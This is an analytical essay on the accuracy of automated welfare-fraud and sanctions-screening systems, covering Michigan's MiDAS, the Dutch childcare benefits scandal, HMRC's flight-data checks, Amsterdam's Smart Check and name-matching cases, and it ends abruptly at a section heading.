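From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), issue fraud determinations. These went further than Robodebt's claims that people owed money, because fraud requires intent.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true because the case was at an early stage. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. For some claimants, it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same error as Robodebt but over a shorter period. If the figures disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefit. If the claimant didn't reply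 within ten days, the software recorded fraud without an employee having to open the file.

The finding of intent rested entirely on the questionnaire. MiDAS sent many of these questionnaires to accounts on the agency's website. It searched claims up to six years old, and people who had long since found work had no reason to log in. Some first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

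The penalty could reach 400 percent of the overpayment. A claimant the software judged to have been overpaid by $2,000 could owe that amount plus an $8,000 penalty, before interest. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that some claimants then went through foreclosure or bankruptcy, had their cars repossessed, or failed credit checks years later. Claimants' lawyers found that the agency could not produce evidence for its accusations.

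The agency made money from its fraud accusations. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The agency had reasons to want the money, since it had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and auditors had criticized it for collecting no fraud penalties for more than three years. Each false accusation brought in up to five times the disputed sum, and the agency lost nothing when the accused person missed its letter, though none of this proves that anyone wanted false accusations.

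### Two error rates for one system

Published accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93 percent or 85 percent. Both figures come from the agency's own reviews, but they are based on different sets of cases.

The 93 percent figure comes from the first review. Michigan Public reports a total of 53,633 fraud cases for the period. The agency at first said that the computer alone had decided 22,427 of these and that staff had played some part in the other 31,000 or so. It reviewed the 22,427 and reversed the fraud finding in 93 percent, or about 21,000.

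The 85 percent comes from the finished review, which Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. By then the agency had counted 62,784 cases and classed 40,195 of them as computer-only. It reversed about 34,000 of those (85 percent) and about 10,000 (44 percent) of the remaining 22,589, in which staff had played some part.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
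| Computer alone, first count | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, final count | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases, final count | 62,784 | about 70% |

If the final count includes the first batch, roughly 74 percent of the cases that the agency added to the computer-only group were reversed, which is why the overall rate fell. Carr's summary pairs the 93 percent rate with about 40,000 wrongly accused people, but that rate comes from the first review, where it amounts to only about 21,000 people. The final count gives around 44,000 reversed findings, at a lower rate.

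MiDAS working alone had a precision of about 15 percent. The reviews give no false-positive rate, because calculating one would require the number of honest claimants the software did not flag. A reversed finding means that the agency could not sustain the fraud charge, but some of the claimants involved may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

Human review may explain part of the drop from 85 to 44 percent. But the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the ones that reached an employee may have been stronger from the start. Even if review explains the whole drop, 44 percent is a terrible figure for a finding of fraud, and it suggests that "some staff involvement" often did not amount to an investigation.

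The agency stopped issuing automated fraud determinations in August 2015 and began to repay what it had taken. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could also seek damages. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them, an average of under $7,000 each.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, as a share of what they pay a nursery or childminder, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. In 2013 the press revealed that gangs had claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the authority began to score applications with a "risk classification model".

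Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials then examined the new applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents living lawfully in the Netherlands can also qualify for the benefit, so the tax authority needed to know only whether a parent's residence was lawful. The tax authority had also kept records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and used nationality when it searched for organized fraud.

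Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who reviewed high-scoring files were not told what had produced the score, so they were left to look for a reason for suspicion in the file. Many families' paperwork contains missing signatures or small arrears, so checking any group more closely will find more of them in that group. A model trained on those results can then rate the group as even riskier.

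Parents could lose their entire childcare benefit over a small shortfall in what they had paid. Suppose a year's childcare costs 10,000 euros, the benefit covers 9,000 and the parents must pay 1,000 themselves. If they could show payments of only 800, the authority held that they had failed a condition of the benefit and demanded the entire 9,000 rather than a proportionate sum. It also labelled many parents, including some with shortfalls this small, as having acted with intent or gross negligence, a category meant for fraudsters. It then refused them the payment plans that it offered to other debtors.

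Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same suspect childminding agency, and for some families the score played no part. In the best-known case, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families connected with one agency in Eindhoven without first establishing what each family had done.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, found that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month. The state promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognized as a victim, and tens of thousands have since qualified.

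In the committee's account, unlike in the other two cases, much of the blame lies with the all-or-nothing rule and the treatment of parents as groups. A better model would not have saved these families, because even one that predicted paperwork faults perfectly, without using nationality, would have sent more of them to officials who treated such faults as fraud.

### What the inquiries could and could not measure

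An inquiry that can demand documents is good at establishing how a system worked. The Royal Commission could show what officials had removed because it could compare the 2014 legal advice with the Cabinet paper. Such an inquiry can also find evidence of motive in savings targets and emails. Courts can settle, for every case at once, whether a practice is legal.

The Australian courts established that all debts based solely on averaging were unlawful, but not how often those debts were wrong, since an unlawful debt can still be correct. The government argued that four of the six people who led the class action really did owe money, but it settled on the first day of the trial, so no judge decided whether they did. Murphy also counted about 202,000 members of the class whose debts rested largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. They went through the same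 frightening process, and many of them had apparently received too much. The government then cancelled or refunded the averaged debts without working out who had owed what, which was fair to the people concerned but means that nobody will ever know Robodebt's precision.

Even Michigan reopened only the cases that had ended in a fraud finding. No inquiry looked for fraud among the claimants the software had passed over, so the sensitivity of all three systems is unknown. A pilot before launch, such as the one Amsterdam ran for its Smart Check, has a better chance of measuring it. It would also be a mistake to treat the three cases as typical of automated welfare checks, because parliaments set up inquiries after disasters, and a system that made few mistakes would not have had one.

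### Why appeals mislead

Agencies often cite appeals as evidence of accuracy, since few people appeal and fewer win. Critics respond that a large share of the appeals often succeed. Neither figure measures how often the agency is wrong. If half of 10,000 fraud findings were mistaken and the tribunal always reached the right answer, both the number of findings overturned and the share of appeals won would still depend on who appealed.

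| Wrongly accused who appeal | Rightly accused who appeal | Appeals | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 600 | 83% |
| 2% | 5% | 350 | 29% |

The true error rate is 50 percent in both rows. In the first row, innocent people are more willing to appeal than guilty people, so the success rate of appeals makes the agency look worse than it is. In the second, the agency looks better than it is because most innocent people never saw the letter, while some guilty people have large debts and good lawyers. Successful appeals amount to 5 percent of all findings in the first row and 1 percent in the second.

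Statistics from real tribunals have further distortions. An agency can drop the cases it expects to lose, as Australia's department tried to do when it recalculated a debt as zero. A tribunal can also correctly apply a bad rule. Until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court upheld demands that parents repay the entire benefit, so a parent who was 200 euros short would lose her appeal, and the statistics would count the decision against her as correct.

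A tribunal's reasons are more useful than the success rate of its appeals. The 29 or so Australian decisions covered a tiny, self-selected fraction of the debts, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the tribunal held that an average could not prove what a person earned in a given fortnight, and this was equally true for the 99,404 people who already had such debts by January 2017. One published ruling of that kind could have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for publishing first-instance decisions that raise significant points of law, and another for bringing them to senior officials' attention.

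## What audits and pilots measured in newer benefit checks

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), and the city of Amsterdam each tried a new benefit check on a limited group before deciding whether to expand it. Both recorded how many of their flags were correct. HMRC expanded its check, and a smaller share of its flags then proved correct than in the trial. Amsterdam dropped its check after the pilot.

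### Flight records as a proxy for emigration

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families living in the UK, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Parents who claim for a newborn may have no more contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so those who emigrate without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger records and return the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

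*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains why a missing return flight is weak evidence of emigration. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the record shows only that someone intended to travel. A family that cancels at the last minute can appear to have left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one such family, whose child had a seizure at departure. Border control data on people leaving might have corrected such mistakes, but the UK collects none.

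The records HMRC used also covered only flights. A mother who flew to Paris and came home by train would still seem to be in France three months later. A family from Belfast could fly out, return through Dublin and drive home across the land border.

HMRC knew that the flight data had gaps, so in the pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records before contacting anyone and ruled out claimants who had evidently kept a job in the UK. This check could not clear self-employed people, but it required nothing from claimants and did not rely on the flight data, so it could catch errors in that data. HMRC then suspended the remaining claimants' benefit and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. If they didn't reply, it ended their payments.

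### From the pilot to the rollout

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* says just 15 investigators worked on it. HMRC estimated that the pilot prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

In May 2025, staff planning the full rollout changed the process at a workshop. HMRC had meant to use experienced compliance officers, but they were not available in time, so temporary staff took their place. The payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff, so the planners moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. They also introduced an untested 14-page letter, with more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks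 of these changes.

The Home Office's matching was also accidentally changed to cover absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. The proportion of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to query parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred new enquiries a week and reached more than 5,000 a week in October. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, rather than software, decided to suspend each payment, although suspension was the standard first step in every enquiry. By the end of October, 23,794 claimants had lost their payments and many were calling to complain. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on the people it had already suspended, and let the rest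 confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 59 percent of the people whose benefit HMRC had stopped were either eligible or removed because they had a job in the UK.

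### Why fewer flags were right

Moving the payroll check explains why thousands of working parents lost money even though HMRC would never have contacted them under the pilot's rules. It does not explain why the share found ineligible fell from 54 to 38 percent, because the National Audit Office included the people removed by the check in both figures. Without them, the share still falls, from 61 to 49 percent. Either the flags had become worse or HMRC had become more lenient in judging them.

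HMRC thinks it had become more lenient. Claimants could now confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the simpler payroll check tended to favor them. The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone process probably lowered the standard of evidence. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson also said the two sets of figures were not comparable, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*.

If HMRC is right, some emigrants kept their benefit and the flags were more accurate than the 38 percent figure suggests. But the pilot's 54 percent may be too high. HMRC ended the benefit of people who never replied, repeating Robodebt's mistake of treating silence as proof, and some of them may have been residents who missed the letter. The published breakdown does not separate people who failed to reply from people whom HMRC showed to be abroad. The five-year period may also have produced worse flags,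 but nobody has measured its effect.

Northern Ireland offers clearer evidence about the proxy, because HMRC used the same process there as elsewhere. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that 82 of the 826 claimants investigated there were ineligible. About 10 percent of flags were therefore correct in Northern Ireland, where people could easily come home by land, compared with about 40 percent in the rest of the UK.

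The results also depended heavily on when cases were counted. HMRC cleared eligible people first, so in December 2025 only 8 percent of closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, low enough to make the scheme look almost worthless. The figure was 41 percent by February 2026 and had settled at 39 percent by late July.

### Savings, compensation and the 2026 changes

HMRC puts its savings from the first rollout at £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. The estimate works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so it probably depends heavily on how long HMRC assumes the payments would have continued. HMRC had forecast, based on the pilot, savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects the savings to fall short of the roughly £350 million the government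 announced in 2024.

That return includes HMRC's spending but not the harm to parents who did nothing wrong. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, out of about 14,000 who were eligible. HMRC finds the low total and the low number of complaints mildly reassuring, but it pays only claimants who can show financial loss or distress, and most of them have to complain first. It also answered more than 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout, and it cannot say how long parents waited on average to get their money back.

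When HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and parents whose child was born after the absence. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it decides.

Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed under the new process by late July were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39 percent in the first rollout, but that figure includes people whom the payroll check cleared late, and the new process removes such people before counting. Without them, the first rollout's figure is also about half, so the remaining flags may be no better than before. The new rate could still rise because ineligible cases take longer to close. The month's notice has helped parents more than any measured improvement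 in precision.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to replace this first screening. It hoped Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators, find more of the faulty applications and save 2.4 million euros a year.

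Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

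The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It gave Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, unusual access. The newsroom's analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' errors, by contrast, more often affected Dutch nationals and women.

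Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. These figures are for the original version, with precision calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. In the last row, Dutch applicants are at a disadvantage, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data merited investigation. Because these base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both groups would have a different precision for each.

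The city chose the measure in the second row, so that the burden of mistaken investigations would fall evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to faulty applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality, and doing the reverse for sound applications. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register still describes the model as better than a member of staff at choosing applications to investigate, although it lists the model as out of use.

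### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the retrained model over several months. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. It was again biased, but in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

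Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. Suppose that 7 percent was the true rate, and that the model's scores were accurate for a population in which half the applications merited investigation. The odds that a new application merited investigation would then be about 13 times lower than in that population, and an application with a score of 0.56 would have only a 9 percent chance of meriting it. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have fixed the new bias.

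Some of that bias may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a gap of 22 percent between the sexes would appear about one time in five even if the model treated both alike. The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city had to compare it with the caseworkers' earlier results.

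Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but wanted about another 12 months to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose choices its own tests had found to be biased. Stopping Smart Check therefore did not remove bias from the system. Judging by the pilot's results, though, keeping it would have meant more investigations with no better chance of finding a problem.

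The city's Participation Council, whose members include benefit recipients, had opposed Smart Check since before the first tests. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that caseworkers discriminated too but thought the city should deal with recipients' real problems, such as rising living costs. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, objected to judging people on data about past behavior at all, and warned that new weights for nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

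### The people nobody checked

Like the systems in the earlier inquiries, these checks had the selective labels problem, in which an agency that checks only the people it flags cannot know how many cases it missed or the true base rate. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a record of a government answer to Parliament, shows that HMRC ended 113 child benefit awards on residency grounds in 2020–21 and 3,017 in 2024–25. The government attributed the increase to better use of data, but the figures do not show whether more claimants were emigrating.

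A model trained on investigation results can also perpetuate gaps in who gets investigated. If caseworkers rarely investigate homeowners, the training data will include few faulty applications from them. The model may then give homeowners low scores, so investigators will continue to leave them alone.

An agency can avoid this circularity by also checking a random sample of the people it did not flag. HMRC's pilot drew its 200,000 claimants at random but investigated only those the Home Office had matched. If its findings were correct, at least 1.1 percent of claimants had emigrated and were still being paid, and the travel data wrongly flagged about 1 percent of everyone else. With a base rate and a false-positive rate both close to 1 percent, about half the flags will be wrong even if the data identifies most emigrants.

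To find out how many emigrants the travel data missed, HMRC would have had to check some of the roughly 196,000 people without a match. Finding 5 emigrants in 1,000 checks would suggest about 980 missed cases in the whole sample and a sensitivity of 70 percent. Finding 20 would suggest a sensitivity of 36 percent. Even 1,000 checks would give only a rough estimate, because finding 5 emigrants is compatible with anything from about 300 to 2,300 missed cases.

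HMRC has one broader measure, its annual estimate of the total cost of fraud and error in child benefit, most recently £270 million, or 2 percent of spending. Marks expects the travel checks to begin to reduce this total in the 2027–28 accounts. If it does not fall, the savings claimed for the scheme will look doubtful, although the total also covers other problems, such as payments for teenagers who have left school.

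Amsterdam trained Smart Check only on people whom its staff had already chosen to investigate. In the tests, investigators rechecked the applications that the model flagged. Lighthouse Reports counts an unflagged application as correctly passed over if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it. A faulty application that both the model and the caseworkers overlooked would therefore count as a success. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which could have revealed many such cases but intruded heavily on everyone's privacy.

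Random checks also burden innocent people, who make up nearly all of the sample when wrongdoing is rare. An agency can reduce this burden by searching its own records first, writing only to the people it cannot clear, and paying them as usual while it waits for a reply.

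## What court records and benchmark tests show about sanctions name matching

HMRC and Amsterdam counted how many of their flags were right. Banks check people against lists of sanctioned individuals and companies. They check far more people than HMRC or Amsterdam, but seldom publish such a count. The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit against an American credit bureau, from a British penalty notice and from a laboratory test.

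### From a name to an alert

When someone opens an account or applies for a loan, software scores how similar their name is to each name on a sanctions list and raises an alert if a score reaches a set threshold. An analyst then compares other details, such as date of birth and nationality, and decides whether the customer is the listed person.

Jaro-Winkler is a widely used name-matching score. OFAC's search tool uses it, along with edit distance (the count of single-letter changes) and a method that compares how names sound, according to Allen and Hatfield's Federal Reserve Board working paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025).

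For example, "Cortez" and "Cortes" each have six letters, five of which match in the same order. The first part of the score averages three fractions: the share of letters that match in the first name, the share that match in the second, and the share of matching letters that are in the same order.

Jaro = (5/6 + 5/6 + 5/5) / 3 = 0.889

The second part raises the score when two names begin with the same letters, because people misspell the start of a name less often than the rest. Each shared opening letter, up to four, adds a tenth of the difference between the initial score and 1.

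Jaro-Winkler = 0.889 + 4 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.889) = 0.933

On a scale of 0 to 100, "Cortez" and "Cortes" score 93, so the pair raises an alert at a threshold of 90 but not at 95. "Gaddafi" and "Qadhafi", two spellings of one Arabic surname, score only 81, because their first letters differ and the score adds a bonus only for names that begin alike. A threshold low enough to match those two spellings would also match "Cortez" with "Cortes".

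### Common names and longer lists

According to Allen and Hatfield, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Names in these languages can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, so OFAC lists alternative spellings for many people. Each alternative helps catch the right person but may also match an unrelated person.

Common names can produce false matches even when everyone spells them the same way. Suppose 3,000 Americans share a first and last name with a listed man. No threshold can separate them from him, because they all score 100. Checking full dates of birth would probably clear all of them, since adults' birth dates are spread over more than 20,000 days. But the list may give only part of his date of birth, or none of it.

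False alerts also increase as lists grow. A bank with a million customers, none of them sanctioned, would get about 20,000 false alerts from a list of 20,000 spellings if each spelling had a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given customer. If governments doubled the list, the bank would get about 40,000, even with the same customers and software. It would gain true matches only if some of the newly listed people banked there. In practice the increase is uneven, because one new entry with a common name can produce more alerts than hundreds of entries with rare names.

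### Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law. According to the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* (Kavanaugh, 2021), the couple had chosen a car and agreed a price when the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion's report on Ramirez carried an alert that his name matched one in the OFAC database. The salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

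The report named two men on the sanctions list, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. It gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976, so anyone who compared the dates could quickly have ruled him out.

TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020), a contractor's software compared only first and last names. The sanctions alert was the only information TransUnion matched by name alone. When it added a tax lien or a bankruptcy to someone's report, it checked at least one other detail, such as an address or date of birth.

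Another customer, Sandra Cortez, had sued over a similar alert in 2005. In 2010 a different appeals court upheld the verdict in her favor and said TransUnion should at least have compared dates of birth where it had them. Treasury officials complained the same year that the product lacked "rudimentary checks". TransUnion changed the wording to "potential match" and started requiring identical first and last names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. It continued to match by name alone until 2013.

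The new, stricter rule still produced about 5,000 false alerts for every million people screened. Even if 10 people in that million were truly on the list and the software caught them all, about 1 alert in 500 would be correct. The rule also made it easier for a listed person to avoid a match by using another spelling.

The appeals court noted that TransUnion had presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct and could not confirm that any alert it sold was accurate. Some alerts may still have been right, because the company may never have learned what happened after it sold them. The court treated all 8,185 people in the class action as falsely labelled, but they were not representative of everyone TransUnion flagged. They had all asked for their own credit files between January and July 2011, which a sanctioned drug trafficker has little reason to do. The class also excluded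 people who never asked for their files, including some who may have lost a loan.

In *Brief for Petitioner*, TransUnion's lawyers (Strickland, Newman and colleagues, 2021) argued that lenders want broad name matching because the penalties for dealing with a listed person are harsh. A lender's employee was then supposed to check each alert. Under TransUnion's contract, clients were not to refuse anyone because of an alert alone. The dealership got its version of the alert from a reseller, and that version said "matches" where TransUnion's instructions called for "potential match". In *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, Ramirez's lawyers (Ogilvie, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) argued that TransUnion had ignored dates of birth available in government records and in its own database.

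The contract separated flagging a name from determining whether the customer was on the sanctions list, but that separation did not hold in practice. TransUnion left the determination to a car salesman, who could lose one sale by turning Ramirez away but risked a federal penalty if he sold to someone on the list.

### Who could sue

A jury awarded the 8,185 people about $60 million, and the appeals court reduced this to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. Federal courts can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm, and Kavanaugh looked for a harm similar to those courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to a reputation. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 to businesses during the seven months, so those people could sue over the inaccurate alerts. The alerts on the other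 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, so those people could not show that somebody else had received the false statement, as defamation law has traditionally required.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, argued in dissent that Congress had given consumers a legal right to sue over false credit reports (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue*, 2021). Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a plaintiff still needed a concrete injury, but she expected her approach to give the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case (Howe, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, 2021).

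The line between the two groups depended partly on timing. Ogilvie and colleagues had pointed out that the figure of 1,853 left out any report TransUnion sold before or after those months. TransUnion had sent out reports on 23 percent of the group in under seven months. At that pace, with the alerts still in place, it would have sent out reports on about 60 percent within two years.

The ruling also lowers what a company pays for the false alerts it creates. At the appeals court's rate of roughly $4,900 a person, paying 1,853 people would bring the company's total to about $9 million instead of $40 million.

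### The price of a missed match

Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for the opposite mistake, missing a customer who was on the sanctions list. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes how the customer, under Russia-related sanctions since 2020, opened an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands, in February 2023. The name on the customer's genuine British passport differed slightly from the one on the list. The forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. The changed letters were common alternatives in English spellings of Russian names, but the bank's software raised no sanctions alert.

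Over the next 18 days the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383, though it had the information to stop most of them. A separate check for politically exposed persons (people in or close to public office) used a commercial list that included the passport spelling, and it flagged the customer the day after the account opened. The employee who reviewed the flag on February 20 found the sanctions but wrongly concluded that both Britain and the European Union had lifted them, when only the EU had. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alerts tend to miss the rare true one. Another £75,000 entered the account before an investigation of a related account exposed the mistake on February 24.

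OFSI halved the penalty from £320,000 because the bank's parent company, Lloyds Banking Group, had reported the breaches itself. Liability was strict, so OFSI did not have to prove that the bank knew it was breaking the law. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) tells other firms to ask whether their screening can handle variant spellings.

A firm can respond to a missed match by lowering its threshold, but this also flags more people who are not under sanctions. Lloyds could instead have copied the spelling from its list of politically exposed persons into its sanctions screening. This would have produced far fewer false alerts than lowering the threshold for every name.

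Still, banks have an incentive to accept a long queue of alerts. Suppose each false alert costs a bank £10 in analyst time and each missed match costs it £320,000. A bank that considered only its own costs would be willing to check up to 32,000 false alerts to avoid one missed match. If regulators discover only one missed match in ten, it would still check up to 3,200. Either way, it would accept a queue in which more than 99.9 percent of alerts were false. This calculation excludes harm to customers, such as losing a house sale during the delay.

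False alerts hurt banks by taking up staff time, slowing payments and annoying customers. TransUnion shows that a company can also face a large verdict for them. But that verdict depended on a law about credit reports, and the dealership that turned Ramirez away was not a defendant.

### How many alerts are false

People in the compliance industry often say that more than 90 percent of sanctions alerts are false, but the figure is hard to trace to a published count. Even Allen and Hatfield, who set out to reduce false alerts, give no rate for a real bank. People quote similar percentages for money-laundering alerts, which come from software that looks for suspicious transactions, so a figure given for one kind of alert may describe the other.

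The TransUnion case is the firmest public evidence, but it concerns only one crude product. It is consistent with a false-match rate well above 90 percent, which is expected when so few customers are on a sanctions list. The industry's figure is therefore believable and may be too low for many banks, but it is closer to an educated guess than a measurement.

The reported share of false alerts also depends on how a bank counts them. A bank that screens its customers every night and raises a new alert each time for the same cleared customer will report a higher share than a bank whose software records the first clearance and doesn't repeat the alert.

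### Language models against older matching methods

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models could do this matching better. They took 260 names of organizations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning, and a near miss with a different meaning. For "Havin Bank Limited", "Havin Bank Ltd" is a variant and "Haven Banking Co." is a near miss. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help write the variants and near misses in small batches, and they reviewed the results. This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

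They then gave the pairs to a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely the two entries were to be the same. The researchers also ran the same pairs through Jaro-Winkler, edit distance, two methods that rearrange words before comparing them, and a "weighted ratio" that picks the best score from several methods. They compared the results at thresholds from 80 to 95.

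The larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio, the best of the older methods, and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The smaller models found just as many true matches and cut false positives by 80 percent. The older methods gave similar scores to variants and near misses, so raising the threshold removed true matches along with false ones. The language models mostly gave scores close to 0 or 100, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

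On raw text, the language models found 40 percent more matches than the average older method. That lead fell to about 17 percent after the researchers wrote simple rules to remove punctuation and spell out abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "Rd". The reduction in false positives shrank much less, because such rules do not help software distinguish between Haven and Havin, which are different banks.

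Language models were also far slower. The larger ones took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, or 0.45 seconds each, while the older methods took about seven milliseconds for all 400. At 0.45 seconds a pair, a larger model would take two and a half hours to compare one customer's name with 20,000 listed spellings.

The researchers therefore tried a cascade, in which simple methods decide the easy cases. It accepts identical entries, rejects pairs with a weighted ratio below 45 and accepts those above 98. Only the remaining pairs go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved it again. Allen and Hatfield expect banks to need such a system for payments, which require almost immediate decisions, but to have time for wider use of language models in account opening and lending. They did not estimate the cost of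 the models or the value of the analysts' time they might save.

### Results a real queue might not repeat

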